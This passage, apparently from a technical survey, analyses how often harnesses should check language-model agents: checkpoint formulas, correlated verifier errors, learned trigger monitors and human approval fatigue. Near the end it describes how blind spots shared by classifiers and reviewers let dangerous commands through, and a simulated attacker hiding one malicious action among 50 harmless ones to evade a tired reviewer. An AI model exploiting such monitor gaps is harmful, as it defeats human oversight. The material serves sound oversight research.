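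Such figures do not prove that one error causes the next. Suppose that nine runs in ten have an error rate of 2% per step and the tenth, on a very hard task, has a rate of 50%, with steps independent within each run. Pooling the runs gives an error rate of 4.6% after a correct step and 37% after a wrong one, much like the real data.

An experiment can separate the two explanations. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum by looking up numbers in a list, and replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. They counted a step as correct if the model updated its previous total properly, even when that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were no less affected. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering showed no such effect, even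 when every earlier answer was wrong.

So one error can lead to another in some models, though the effect may be weaker in newer agents that reason before they act. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also reports a small positive correlation between step errors, and in only one of four conditions. But reasoning does not protect an agent from building on a false belief, because that belief may be its only account of what happened.

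For most of the ten models in *Beyond pass@1* (2026), success fell faster with task length than a constant rate predicts. The paper infers from this that errors are correlated, but that inference is doubtful. If a single error is enough to fail a task, bunched errors make success more likely because more runs have none. At the software-repair rates above, 43% of 28-step runs would have no errors, compared with 25% if the same number of wrong steps were scattered at random. A faster fall suggests that first errors become more frequent in long tasks, or that agents recover from fewer of them.

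*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls independent errors a useful null model but not a confirmed law, which seems right.

### What this does to evenly spaced checks

Early bunching of errors has little effect on how well evenly spaced checks work. In Keller's version of the square-root rule, the best frequency of checks is proportional to the square root of the current error rate. If half of all errors arise in the first 18% of a run, and the rate is constant before and after that point, the early rate is 4.6 times the later one. Checks should then be 2.1 times as frequent early on. But the best evenly spaced schedule is only 6% worse than this ideal one. With perfect checks, an evenly spaced schedule finds each error after half an interval on average, whether the error arises early or late.

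The best interval between checks is shorter when errors cause further errors. Suppose the square-root rule gives an interval of 20 steps, and each undetected error causes new ones at a rate of one per 20 steps, as do the new errors. The expected harm from one error then grows exponentially until the next check, and the best interval falls to about 15 steps. Keeping the 20-step interval raises the total loss from checking and errors by about 5%.

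Errors that the agent can no longer repair by the time of the check cause a much larger loss. Zhao and colleagues marked the "lock-in" of each failed run, the point after which they saw no correct recovery. In the median run, the decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first visible sign at about step 16. In one run, a command to change directory failed silently at step 2. The agent built a website in the wrong place, and the first error message appeared at step 23.

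With a check every 20 steps, more than half of these runs would have locked in before the first check. The typical time available for repair was even shorter than the medians suggest. In 39% of runs, no steps separated the error from lock-in, while 44% had at least three steps between them and 20% had more than ten. The delay-time model used for worn aircraft parts applies here, with lock-in in place of fracture. The published percentages can be used to put bounds on how many errors perfect checks would catch.

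| Steps between checks | Decisive errors caught before lock-in |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61% |
| 3 | 50–55% |
| 5 | 38–51% |
| 10 | 29–47% |

These figures leave out errors that agents corrected themselves. They may also be too pessimistic, because lock-in means only that the agent did not recover on its own, and a checker that explains the error might still rescue the run after that point. The agents used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and current models may allow more time to correct an error.

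Real checks also miss many errors. Zhao and colleagues had another model read the beginnings of 600 runs and judge whether each had already locked in. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it detected at most 29% of the locked-in runs and flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in. When it was given only the task's name and not the requirements, it detected 18% of the locked-in runs.

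## Verifying a language-model agent every k steps

Checkpoints and rollback can also protect an agent's work if the harness checks that work before each save. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (not the group that marked lock-in points) calculate how many steps to leave between checks and test the result on GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models.

### The checkpoint law

Suppose a task has n steps, each of which takes one model call and builds on the step before. Each step independently goes wrong with probability ε, and one wrong step invalidates every later step. After every k steps, the harness runs a check that is always correct and uses as much compute as c_v model calls. If the check finds an error, the agent redoes all k steps.

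One attempt at a segment of k steps costs k + c_v. It succeeds only if every step is right, which has probability (1 − ε)^k, so the segment takes (1 − ε)^(−k) attempts on average. With n/k segments, the expected cost of the task is

T(k) = (n/k)(k + c_v)(1 − ε)^(−k).

To find the cheapest interval, write β = −ln(1 − ε), which is close to ε when errors are rare. The logarithm of T(k)/n is ln(1 + c_v/k) + βk, and its derivative is β − c_v/(k(k + c_v)). Setting this to zero gives k² + c_v·k = c_v/β, whose positive solution is

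k* = ½(√(c_v² + 4c_v/β) − c_v).

When errors are rare and checks require few resources, k* is close to √(c_v/ε). This is Young's rule without the factor of 2, and the same form applies to silent errors in large computations.

The table uses n = 16, ε = 0.049 and c_v = 0.874, the values that Zhao and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Astra.

| Steps between checks | Average attempts per segment | Expected cost (model calls) |
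|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 25.4 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 23.8 |
| 8 | 1.49 | 26.5 |
| 16 | 2.23 | 37.7 |

The formula gives k* ≈ 3.8, so checking every fourth step is best. Without checks, the task would take only 16 calls, but the result would be right just 45% of the time.

The cost is again fairly flat near the minimum. An operator who underestimated the agent's error rate by a factor of four would check every eight steps, and the cost would be 11% above the minimum. Very long intervals are worse than very short ones because the number of attempts grows exponentially with k, so when the error rate is uncertain, it is safer to check too often than too rarely. A single check at the end raises the cost 58% above the minimum, compared with 32% for checking every step.

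### The GPT-6 Astra experiments

The main test task was a chain of 16 calculations. In each one, the model multiplied a number by a given constant, added another constant and kept the last 16 digits (x → (ax + b) mod 10¹⁶). Zhao and colleagues used one set of chains to measure the model's error rate, which was 4.9% per step, and found that a yes-or-no check by the model used 0.874 times as many tokens as a step. They then fixed their forecasts before running new chains. They predicted that 44.8% of chains without checks would be correct, and 51 out of 100 were.

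To test the law itself, they used a program as a perfect check and assigned it three different prices.

| Price of a check (model calls) | k* from the formula | Cheapest interval tested, both forecast and measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 8 |
| 16 | 11.6 | 16 |

The forecasts were right all three times, though the third success was partly luck, because when a check takes 16 calls the formula gives nearly the same total for checking every 8 steps (71.7 calls) as for checking once at the end (71.5). When a check takes 1 call, the formula predicted a total of 24.4 calls for k = 4, and the measured total was 24.2.

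The final test compared several policies on 100 fresh chains each, with a target failure rate of at most 10%. The policies included no checks, repeated sampling, checking every step, rolling back whole segments, and a combination of the last two. A rule fixed in advance selected rollback with k = 4. Of the policies that met the target, it used the fewest calls. It failed on one of its 100 chains and used 25.2 calls on average, exactly as forecast.

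The checkpoint law gives 23.8 for this case, while the paper forecasts 25.2. The paper does not show how it calculated this forecast, but the difference probably comes from errors in the check. The appendix indicates that the forecasts for this comparison used the real check's measured error rates, and that only the test with assigned prices assumed a perfect check. A check that wrongly rejected about 5% of good segments would raise the result from 23.8 to 25.2. The one failed chain also suggests an imperfect check, since a perfect one would have let no error through.

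Checking was easier in this experiment than usual because an outside program did part of each segment check. Four steps of the form ax + b combine into a single step of the same form, and the program computed the combined constants without adding to the work of the check. Checking four steps therefore took no more work than checking one. Most agent work has no such shortcut, so the test supports the law's arithmetic and the choice of policy but provides little evidence of how well an agent could check its own segments.

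### Retries that repeat the mistake

The law also assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. If some segments are much harder than others, the average number of attempts rises. Suppose nine segments in ten succeed 87.6% of the time and the tenth succeeds 30%. The average success rate is still 82%, as in the example with k = 4, but the average number of attempts rises from 1.22 to 1.36 and the cost from 23.8 to 26.5.

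GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply between points in the chain, although the measured number of attempts stayed close to the forecast. Zhao and colleagues prove a weaker form of the law that allows for such variation. If the error rate always stays between two limits, whatever happened before, the expected cost lies between the values of T(k) at those limits. This also covers errors that cluster early in a run.

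No such limit exists if the fault lies in the plan, as it often did in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. A harness that keeps rolling back an agent with a faulty plan will never finish, so it needs a cap on retries and a way to change the plan.

Another experiment used larger steps. Each chain consisted of 16 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and each problem used the previous answer. When GPT-6 Astra ran a check after every problem, it got all 70 chains entirely right. When it solved each chain in one call without checks, it still got the final answer right in 65 of 70, and it used 1,311 input tokens per chain instead of 3,217. For a strong model, then, dividing a task into many small checked steps may not be worth the extra tokens if an occasional error is acceptable.

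Two other studies also found that the interval matters. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that having a verifier check every piece of a model's reasoning was often not best, but that checking only every fourth piece was too sparse. In *Cadence* (2026), struggling coding agents solved 24% of their tasks when inspected every 3 steps and 14% when inspected every 15.

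### Checks that make mistakes

A real verifier accepts some wrong steps and rejects some right ones. Call the probabilities of these two mistakes p_a and p_r. Suppose that the harness runs t checks on each step, keeps the step only if all of them pass, and otherwise has the agent try again. In a single attempt, the step is right and passes with probability (1 − ε)(1 − p_r)^t, or is wrong and passes with probability ε·p_a^t. The odds that an accepted step is wrong are therefore

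ε/(1 − ε) × (p_a/(1 − p_r))^t.

Each extra check multiplies the odds of an accepted error by p_a/(1 − p_r). With p_a = 20% and p_r = 5%, this factor is 0.21, so every check removes about four fifths of the remaining risk. But extra checks also discard more good work, and with 14 checks the harness would reject more than half of all correct steps.

This calculation assumes the checks are independent, so that an error that passed the first check is no more likely than any other to pass the second. Suppose instead that 15% of errors pass every check, while each of the others has a 5.9% chance of passing any one check. The average chance of a false acceptance is still 20%, so testing a single check could not distinguish the two cases. The table shows the results for a 16-step task.

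| Checks per step | Cost (model calls) | Task wrong, independent checks | Task wrong, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 33 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 51 | 3.6% | 13.0% |
| 3 | 71 | 0.8% | 13.4% |

With a shared blind spot, the second check helps little and the third makes things slightly worse. Almost all the remaining errors are ones the verifier always misses, while each extra check still rejects 5% of the correct steps. Even if the verifier never rejected a correct step, an unlimited number of checks would leave the task wrong about 12% of the time.

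Checking more often does not help against a blind spot either. With a single imperfect check after every fourth step, the task is wrong 17% of the time, almost the same as with a check after every step. In both cases, only one check can catch each error, because once a wrong state passes and becomes the new checkpoint, later checks test only whether the work followed correctly from that state.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates how far error estimates can be off when repeated checks are wrongly assumed to be independent. In one example, half of all answers start out wrong, the verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and its verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If the checks were independent, 0.24% of the answers that passed five checks would be wrong. With the correlation, 4.7% are wrong, about 20 times the independent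 estimate. After ten checks, the share is about 3,000 times the independent estimate. Han tested the theory on simulated data, so the example illustrates how large the mistake could be but doesn't show how real verifiers behave.

Quick, imperfect checks can still reduce the total number of calls if a better check backs them up. Zhao and colleagues give an example of 1,020 steps with an error rate of 5%. A quick check takes 0.2 calls, accepts 1% of errors and rejects 5% of correct steps, while a perfect check of a segment takes 2 calls. With only perfect checks, the total is 1.81 calls per step at the best interval. With only quick checks, each step needs two to keep the chance of failure below 5%, and the total is 1.63 calls per step. With one quick check per step and a perfect check every 51 steps, the total falls to 1.41 calls per step, and the perfect checks catch every error the quick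 checks miss.

### How independent are model verifiers?

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. It measured how much accuracy a solver would gain if it kept trying until a verifier accepted its answer. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the verifier came from a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

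Part of the explanation may be that reasoning models already check their work as they go, so a second look by the same model adds little. Lu and colleagues found signs of this checking, such as the words "let me check", in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models but only 1–2% of outputs from older models. Han cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when they checked their work, although they caught the same errors when somebody else presented them.

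Verifiers from different companies are not independent either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. If the errors of m judges have an average correlation ρ, the panel contains about as much information as

m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The right answer in this test was the majority opinion of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

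Better models still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right in 91–93% of cases, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. When one judge was wrong, a second was also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with the 8% expected if their errors were independent. A second such judge would therefore catch only about 40% of the errors that the first missed.

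Errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different companies as between models from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models share more of their errors, but in that study a common developer or base model did raise the correlation. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the correlation between the errors of frontier models and small open-weight models was only 0.07, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. A mixed panel of 11 scored 91.5% by majority vote on the main set of questions, slightly below the three frontier models' 93.3%. On a second set, about safety, the mixed panel scored higher, 71.3% against 68.0%.

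One paper, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), points the other way. It had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 check agents' work against lists of requirements. On average, their sets of errors overlapped by only 16.1% for research tasks and 20.6% for coding. Some models were strict and others lenient, and GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as mandatory. These tasks are closer to real agent work than choosing between two answers. But a small overlap does not prove that verifiers err independently. If overlap means the errors two verifiers share as a proportion of all the errors either makes, two independent verifiers that are each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by about 5%.

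A verifier can also repeat its errors across attempts. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined a verifier's errors on eight answers by a small Qwen model to the same question. The errors had a correlation of 0.53, so the eight answers gave about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was strong for answers that are hard to parse, such as fractions and intervals, and close to zero where only the formatting differed. If a verifier wrongly rejects a correct fraction, it will probably reject the next correct attempt too, and the agent will waste its retries.

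The main lesson for an operator is to measure a verifier on the agent's own mistakes. Zhao and colleagues found that their check performed differently on natural errors than on planted ones, so a test with planted errors could give the wrong value of p_a. Han points out that two verdicts on each error in a sample of real errors are enough to estimate the correlation.

### Evidence instead of another opinion

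The same model can find more of its errors if it has to look at evidence. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt banking, law and consulting tasks ten times each. When all ten attempts agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one attempt was right in 74% of cases, but the most common answer was right in only 47%.

Their harness therefore uses two instances of the model. One compares the attempts and settles disagreements by consulting the source files. The other tries to disprove the agreed values, for example by recalculating a total or checking the currency in the original report. Choosing among the ten attempts this way and revising the chosen one raised Claude's average score across five benchmarks by 6.4 points over a single attempt. A verifier with the same files and tools, but without these instructions,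 achieved only about half of the gain from better selection. Running ten attempts per task takes a lot of compute, and most harnesses could not do it every few steps.

A program that runs the agent's code or recalculates its figures may also miss errors, but they are less likely to be the ones the model misses. A simple automatic test can therefore be more useful than a third or fourth model.

### When a longer segment costs more to check

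The checkpoint law has its minimum at more than one step only because the price c_v does not depend on k. A verifier that reads every step needs more time for a longer segment. If its cost is proportional to the length, say ηk, the expected cost of the task is

n(1 + η)(1 − ε)^(−k),

which rises with k, so the best interval is k = 1. The verifier reads each step once per attempt, whatever the interval. Short segments therefore add nothing to the cost of checking, and they waste less work when something goes wrong. With η = 0.874 and the other numbers as before, the cost is 31.5 calls for k = 1, 36.7 for k = 4 and 67.0 for k = 16.

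Most checks also involve a fixed amount of work, such as reading the task description or starting a test environment. For a check that takes v + ηk calls, Zhao and colleagues show that the original formula for k* still holds with v/(1 + η) in place of c_v. If the fixed part takes 2 calls, the best interval is 5.4 steps without a proportional part. Adding 0.3 calls per step shortens it only slightly, to 4.8 steps.

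Some verifiers reread the whole run at every check. Each check then takes more calls as the run gets longer, so the intervals between checks should grow too. If the verifier needs 0.02 calls for each step of history, a check takes 2 calls at step 100 and 8 calls at step 400, and the best interval grows from about 5 steps to about 9. Saving a checked summary and reading only what came after it would avoid this growth, but later checks would then miss any error in the summary.

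In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 ways of checking the work of seven coding models. In the best group, a separate model reviewed the finished work before the harness accepted it. The reviewer could run its own tests, and the agent then fixed the problems the reviewer had found. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, this review raised the share of solved tasks by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points and brought the total cost to 1.13–1.25 times the original. Rejecting the agent's first attempt to finish and making it check its own work raised the share by 2.1 to 6.0 points, at 1.60–1.76 times the original cost.

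In a 50-step run, a review that adds 13–25%, including repairs, is equivalent to 6 to 12 extra steps. At an error rate of 4.9% per step, the formula would then recommend a review about every 8 to 11 steps. This is a rough estimate, because the critic was imperfect and a review of a short segment should add less, but it suggests that one review at the end is not enough for long runs. The agents' own testing did not make up for this, since they ran a recognisable check after only 6–14% of their editing turns before editing again or finishing.

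### Actions that cannot be undone

The law assumes that a rollback removes every effect of the rejected steps. The harness can easily do this for the agent's context by deleting the text written since the last checkpoint. *Revisable by Design* (2026) contrasts the context with the outside world, which the harness can restore only in part. It can replace a changed file with a saved copy, but it cannot take back an email or a payment.

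Rollback can make matters worse, because the agent repeats the segment's actions at every attempt. With k = 4 in the example, a segment takes 1.22 attempts on average, so the agent would send an email in that segment an average of 1.22 times. With a single check at the end, the average would be 2.23. The harness has to record which actions it has carried out and prevent the agent from repeating them.

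An irreversible action based on an error also does harm that redoing the work cannot repair. Suppose that a share r of steps are irreversible and that each one taken after an error costs as much as K model calls. The j-th step of a segment rests on an error with probability of about jε, which averages ε(k + 1)/2 over the segment. The cost per step is then about

1 + c_v/k + εk + rεK(k + 1)/2,

and the best interval is

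√(c_v/(ε(1 + rK/2))).

If one step in 20 is irreversible and a wrong one does damage equivalent to 200 calls, the best interval between checks falls from 4.2 steps to 1.7. Even with a check after every step, wrong actions still cause an average loss equivalent to 0.49 calls per step, because each check comes after the action.

The remedy is an extra check before every irreversible step, which adds only 0.04 calls per step here. A perfect check removes the whole loss of 0.49, and one that accepts 20% of errors leaves about 0.10. Regular checks on the reversible work can then go back to about one every four steps.

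*Cordon* (2026) holds back all external effects until the harness has validated the work, and guarantees rollback only for local state it can restore. *MemTX* (2026) blocks irreversible tool calls while the beliefs behind them are provisional, but lets reversible ones through. Such protection is still rare. Of the 435 works that the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) covers, only 27 describe any way to roll back.

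Holding an action back does not work when the agent needs its result to continue, as when it emails someone and needs the reply. The harness then has to release the action based on the checks it has. If those checks all miss the same errors, running them again adds little protection, so a high-stakes action justifies a different kind of check, such as a program or a person.

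## Fixed schedules against checks triggered by events

A harness can check an agent's work at fixed intervals or wait for a sign of trouble, such as the agent repeating the same click. Triggered checks could catch errors sooner and leave sound work alone, but only if the sign appears when the agent goes wrong. In one 2026 experiment, people checked an agent's work on a schedule calculated in advance, while another from that year used learned triggers to decide when a large model should check a small one.

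### When to ask a person

Most commercial agents finish a task alone and show the user only the result. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise real agents in this way, and seven of them disliked it. Their work followed a common pattern:

1. **Confirm.** The user compares the final screen with the result they wanted.
2. **Diagnose.** If something is wrong, the user goes through the agent's steps from the beginning until they find the first wrong one.
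3. **Correct.** The user tells the agent what it should have done.
4. **Redo.** The agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

The model assigns a time to each stage: t_c to confirm, t_d to inspect one step, t_f to explain the correction and t_r to redo one step. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i and will next look after step j, and each step is right with probability p. The expected remaining time is

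T[i,j] = t_c + p^(j−i)·V[j] + Σ p^(m−i−1)(1 − p) × ((m − i)t_d + t_f + (j − m + 1)t_r + V[m − 1]),

where the sum runs over every possible first wrong step m from i + 1 to j, and V[i] is the smallest T[i,j] for any choice of j. The second term covers the case where all the steps are right. In the sum, the user inspects m − i steps, explains the correction and waits while the agent redoes everything from step m to step j. The process then continues from step m − 1, the last one known to be right. Unlike the closed-form rule for checking every k steps, this model keeps the good steps before an error but charges for the time needed to find it.

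Dynamic programming finds the schedule by working backwards from the end of the task. One of the paper's simulations has 16 steps with p = 0.91, and allows 10 seconds to confirm, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to redo one. The time t_f can be left out because every error needs a correction whatever the schedule. From step 15 the only choice is to check after step 16, so V[15] = 10 + 0.09 × (3 + 10 + V[15]), or 12.3 seconds. From step 14, checking after both steps 15 and 16 would take 24.5 seconds, while checking only after step 16 takes 15.8, so it is better to skip the check after step 15. Repeating this comparison back to the start gives a check about every four steps.

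The best schedule depends strongly on the agent's accuracy. For a 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues report checks at nearly every step when accuracy is 70% or lower. The number of checks they report falls rapidly above 80%, reaching a single check at the end at 99%. With the timings above, the printed equation also gives a single check at 99%, but it gives one every two steps at 70%, so the published curve may use different timings. The model also allows steps to differ in difficulty and places more checks where the agent is known to be weak.

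### The test with 48 people

To compare schedules fairly, Zhou and colleagues used a simulated agent with fixed speeds and planted errors. Each of the 48 participants supervised it in three tasks: filling a shopping cart (8 steps), editing an image (12 steps) and playing the cooking game Overcooked (16 steps). They did each task twice, once with the model's intermediate confirmations and once with a confirmation only at the end.

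Intermediate confirmation cut the average completion time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, a 13.54% reduction. Times fell by 17% for shopping, 7% for image editing and 16% for Overcooked. Participants confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to consider. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate confirmation.

The benefit came almost entirely from runs where the agent went wrong early, in which the checks cut the time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% for errors in the middle and increased it by 4.5% for late errors. Every run in the comparison contained an error, but an agent with the step accuracies assumed in the model would complete about a third of these tasks without one. Intermediate checks only add time to error-free runs, so the average saving in normal use would probably be smaller.

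The number of checks mattered more than their exact position. Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with checks at random steps in simulations, and the best random policy used the same number of checks and took only slightly longer.

### Learned triggers for a computer-use agent

Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, had a small, cheap model operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, with a larger model in reserve. They identified two common failures of the small model. In a stall, it repeats actions without making progress. In silent semantic drift, it keeps taking plausible steps after departing from what the user wanted, for example on the wrong settings page.

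Each of the two failures has its own trigger, a small text classifier that runs after every step. The classifier takes as input the agent's stated reasoning and actions from that step and up to five previous steps.

- The **stuck monitor** estimates whether the agent has stalled. If its score passes a threshold, the large model takes over the next action.
- The **milestone monitor** also receives the task description and estimates whether the agent has just completed a meaningful part of the task. If so, the large model compares screenshots from before and after that part, and takes over if the work looks wrong.

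To train the monitors, Wei and colleagues collected 300 runs, had GPT-5.2 label each run's steps five times, and discarded steps whose labels disagreed too much. They compared the triggers with a check by the same large model every 3, 5 or 7 steps. The table shows the best of these three schedules on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and WebArena, a set of website tasks. The small and large models were EvoCUA-8B and Kimi K2.5 on OSWorld, and AgentTrek-32B and GPT-5.2 on WebArena.

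| Policy | OSWorld, tasks solved | OSWorld, cost per task | WebArena, tasks solved | WebArena, cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 43.3% | $0.02 | 30.3% | $0.005 |
| Best fixed schedule | 55.1% | $0.07 | 52.5% | $0.24 |
| Learned triggers | 58.2% | $0.05 | 58.8% | $0.21 |
| Large model alone | 60.1% | $0.13 | 60.1% | $0.34 |

Triggered checks were cheaper than fixed ones on both benchmarks. They also solved about 11 more of the 360 OSWorld tasks, a difference that could easily be chance, and about 50 more of the 812 WebArena tasks, which is harder to attribute to chance. Wei and colleagues attribute the WebArena gap to its short runs, which average about ten steps, so a fixed check easily comes too early or too late.

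The comparison somewhat favours the triggers, because the fixed schedule had no stuck monitor. A fixed schedule with a stuck monitor and a check just before the agent finishes would have been a stronger baseline.

The two monitors also differ in reliability. Measured against GPT-5.2's labels, the stuck monitor found 92.0% of the stalled steps, while the milestone monitor found 64.9% of the milestones. An error at a missed milestone can still be caught, because the next check covers all the work since the last verified milestone. If the monitor misses milestones at random, the average gap between checks becomes about 1.5 times as long. The problem is worse when an agent describes its wrong work convincingly. Both monitors depend on the agent's own account, so an agent's false belief could also make the trigger wrong.

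### When a trigger should beat a schedule

A trigger is useful only if its signal varies with the chance of error. The possible saving follows from the rule that the frequency of checks should be proportional to the square root of the current error rate. Suppose a signal marks 10% of steps as risky. If those steps contain 10% of the errors, the signal is worthless. If they contain half of the errors, the harness should check them three times as often as the rest, which reduces the total loss from checks and errors by 11% compared with an even schedule. If they contain 90% of the errors, the reduction is 40%. A moderately informative signal therefore saves little, and a simple schedule may be good enough.

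An agent's own uncertainty could trigger checks, but it can be nearly useless as a signal during a run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five measures of uncertainty on difficult research questions, including the confidence that the agent stated at each step. They report each measure's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run looks more uncertain than a randomly chosen successful one, for which chance is 0.5. No measure averaged more than 0.60 halfway through the runs, though stated confidence reached 0.85 at the end.

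If the scores of failed and successful runs follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of successful runs would catch 57% of failures at an AUROC of 0.85, but only 18% at 0.60. Flagging 10% of runs at random would catch 10% of failures.

Li and colleagues' experiments favoured letting a search agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence was low. A plausible reason is that agents often switch lines of search, on average 8.5 times per run on one of the benchmarks, so low confidence in the current line is weak evidence about the final answer. Waiting until the end suits web searches, which change nothing outside the agent, but an agent that deletes files or sends payments may already have done damage by then.

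A check may not help even when a run is likely to fail. *LEASH* (2026) uses uncertainty to decide when a weak computer-use agent should hand over to a stronger one, but it acknowledges that its score estimates only the likelihood of failure, not whether the handover would help. If both models struggle with the same task, the handover costs money without improving the result.

### The errors a trigger cannot see

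Even a good trigger is dangerous to use alone if it cannot detect one kind of error. Suppose a run of 200 steps has an average of two errors, arising at random times, and every scheduled check finds all the errors present. Four in five errors are stalls, which the trigger detects after three steps. The rest are drift, which never sets it off.

| Policy | Checks per run, without false alarms | Average duration of a stall | Average duration of drift | Average over all errors | Longest possible drift |
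|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger only | 1.6 | 3 steps | 100 steps | 22.4 steps | 200 steps |
| Check every 20 steps | 10 | 10 steps | 10 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
| Trigger and check every 50 steps | 5.6 | 3 steps | 25 steps | 7.4 steps | 50 steps |

The trigger catches 80% of the errors almost at once, but the average error lasts more than twice as long as with the fixed schedule. Drift remains latent until the run ends, even with a more sensitive stall detector. Adding a check every 50 steps limits drift to 50 steps and gives the lowest average duration, with just over half as many checks as the 20-step schedule.

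The square-root rule also gives the best interval for the backup schedule. If the trigger catches a share s of errors immediately, only (1 − s)λ remain for the scheduled checks, so the best interval grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − s). With s = 80%, the factor is about 2.2, and an interval of 20 steps becomes about 45. The scheduled check must use different evidence from the trigger, because it may miss the same drift if both rely on the same summary.

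### Other tests of adaptive checking

In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score each action that a coding agent proposes. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model picks one before anything runs. The system compared alternatives at only 3.4% of steps. On 500 software repairs, it raised the share that MiniMax-M2.7 solved from 75.5% to 77.2%, at 1.09 times the original cost. Comparing alternatives at every step with an untrained small model gave 76.4% at 2.26 times the cost.

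The differences in accuracy are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so the saving in compute is the clearer result. Even that saving is slightly overstated, because Zou and colleagues did not count the compute used by the small model, which scores every step. In a preliminary test, they compared alternatives only when the agent was closing out its work, about 4% of steps. This solved 76.6% of tasks, against 76.0% with a comparison at every step, and did better than checks at a fixed frequency. An easily recognised event, such as the agent's attempt to finish, can therefore be a good trigger without a learned risk score.

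Zhang and colleagues tested two ways of reminding a coding agent to check its own work, as part of a comparison of verification designs. Reminders immediately after an edit raised the share of solved tasks by 3.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and 3.6 on a set of software repairs. Reminders they called periodic raised it by 3.8 and 3.1 points. The similar results are not surprising, because the periodic reminders also followed edits, but a few turns later.

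Checks at fixed intervals during a run can still beat a single check at the end. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) reports that an agent's success rate on OSWorld was 21.7% without a verifier, 24.9% with a verifier that checked only at the end, and 26.5% with one that checked every five steps. On a set of visual web tasks, the corresponding rates were 45.0%, 54.0% and 54.9%.

### People who confirm too often

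Zhou and colleagues assume in their model that a person who looks at a wrong result will notice it. Their sessions lasted about 15 minutes, too short to show what happens after dozens of confirmations.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked them to approve its commands. Once per session, the approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

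Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with the classifier. The testers were not protecting their own code, so people at work may be more careful. The testers who had answered 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. But real users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that the habit also exists outside the laboratory.

The testers added little as a second check, rejecting only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. They were less likely to catch these commands than dangerous commands in general, so the two checks were not independent.

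Asking people to confirm entries more often can make errors last longer if they pay less attention each time. Suppose that people notice 17% of errors when asked at the original interval, but only 5% when asked three times as often. By the formula for imperfect checks, the average duration of an error then rises from 5.4 to 6.5 of the original intervals.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated reviewer fatigue over 125 agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer judges the first 25 requests perfectly, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to 20%. Sending the reviewer every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy sent 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. There is an optimum because the simulation assumes fatigue, and Anthropic's figures suggest that real reviewers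 start far below perfect. The paper also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The malicious action got through 40% of the time when the guard sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions, and never when it sent 26%.

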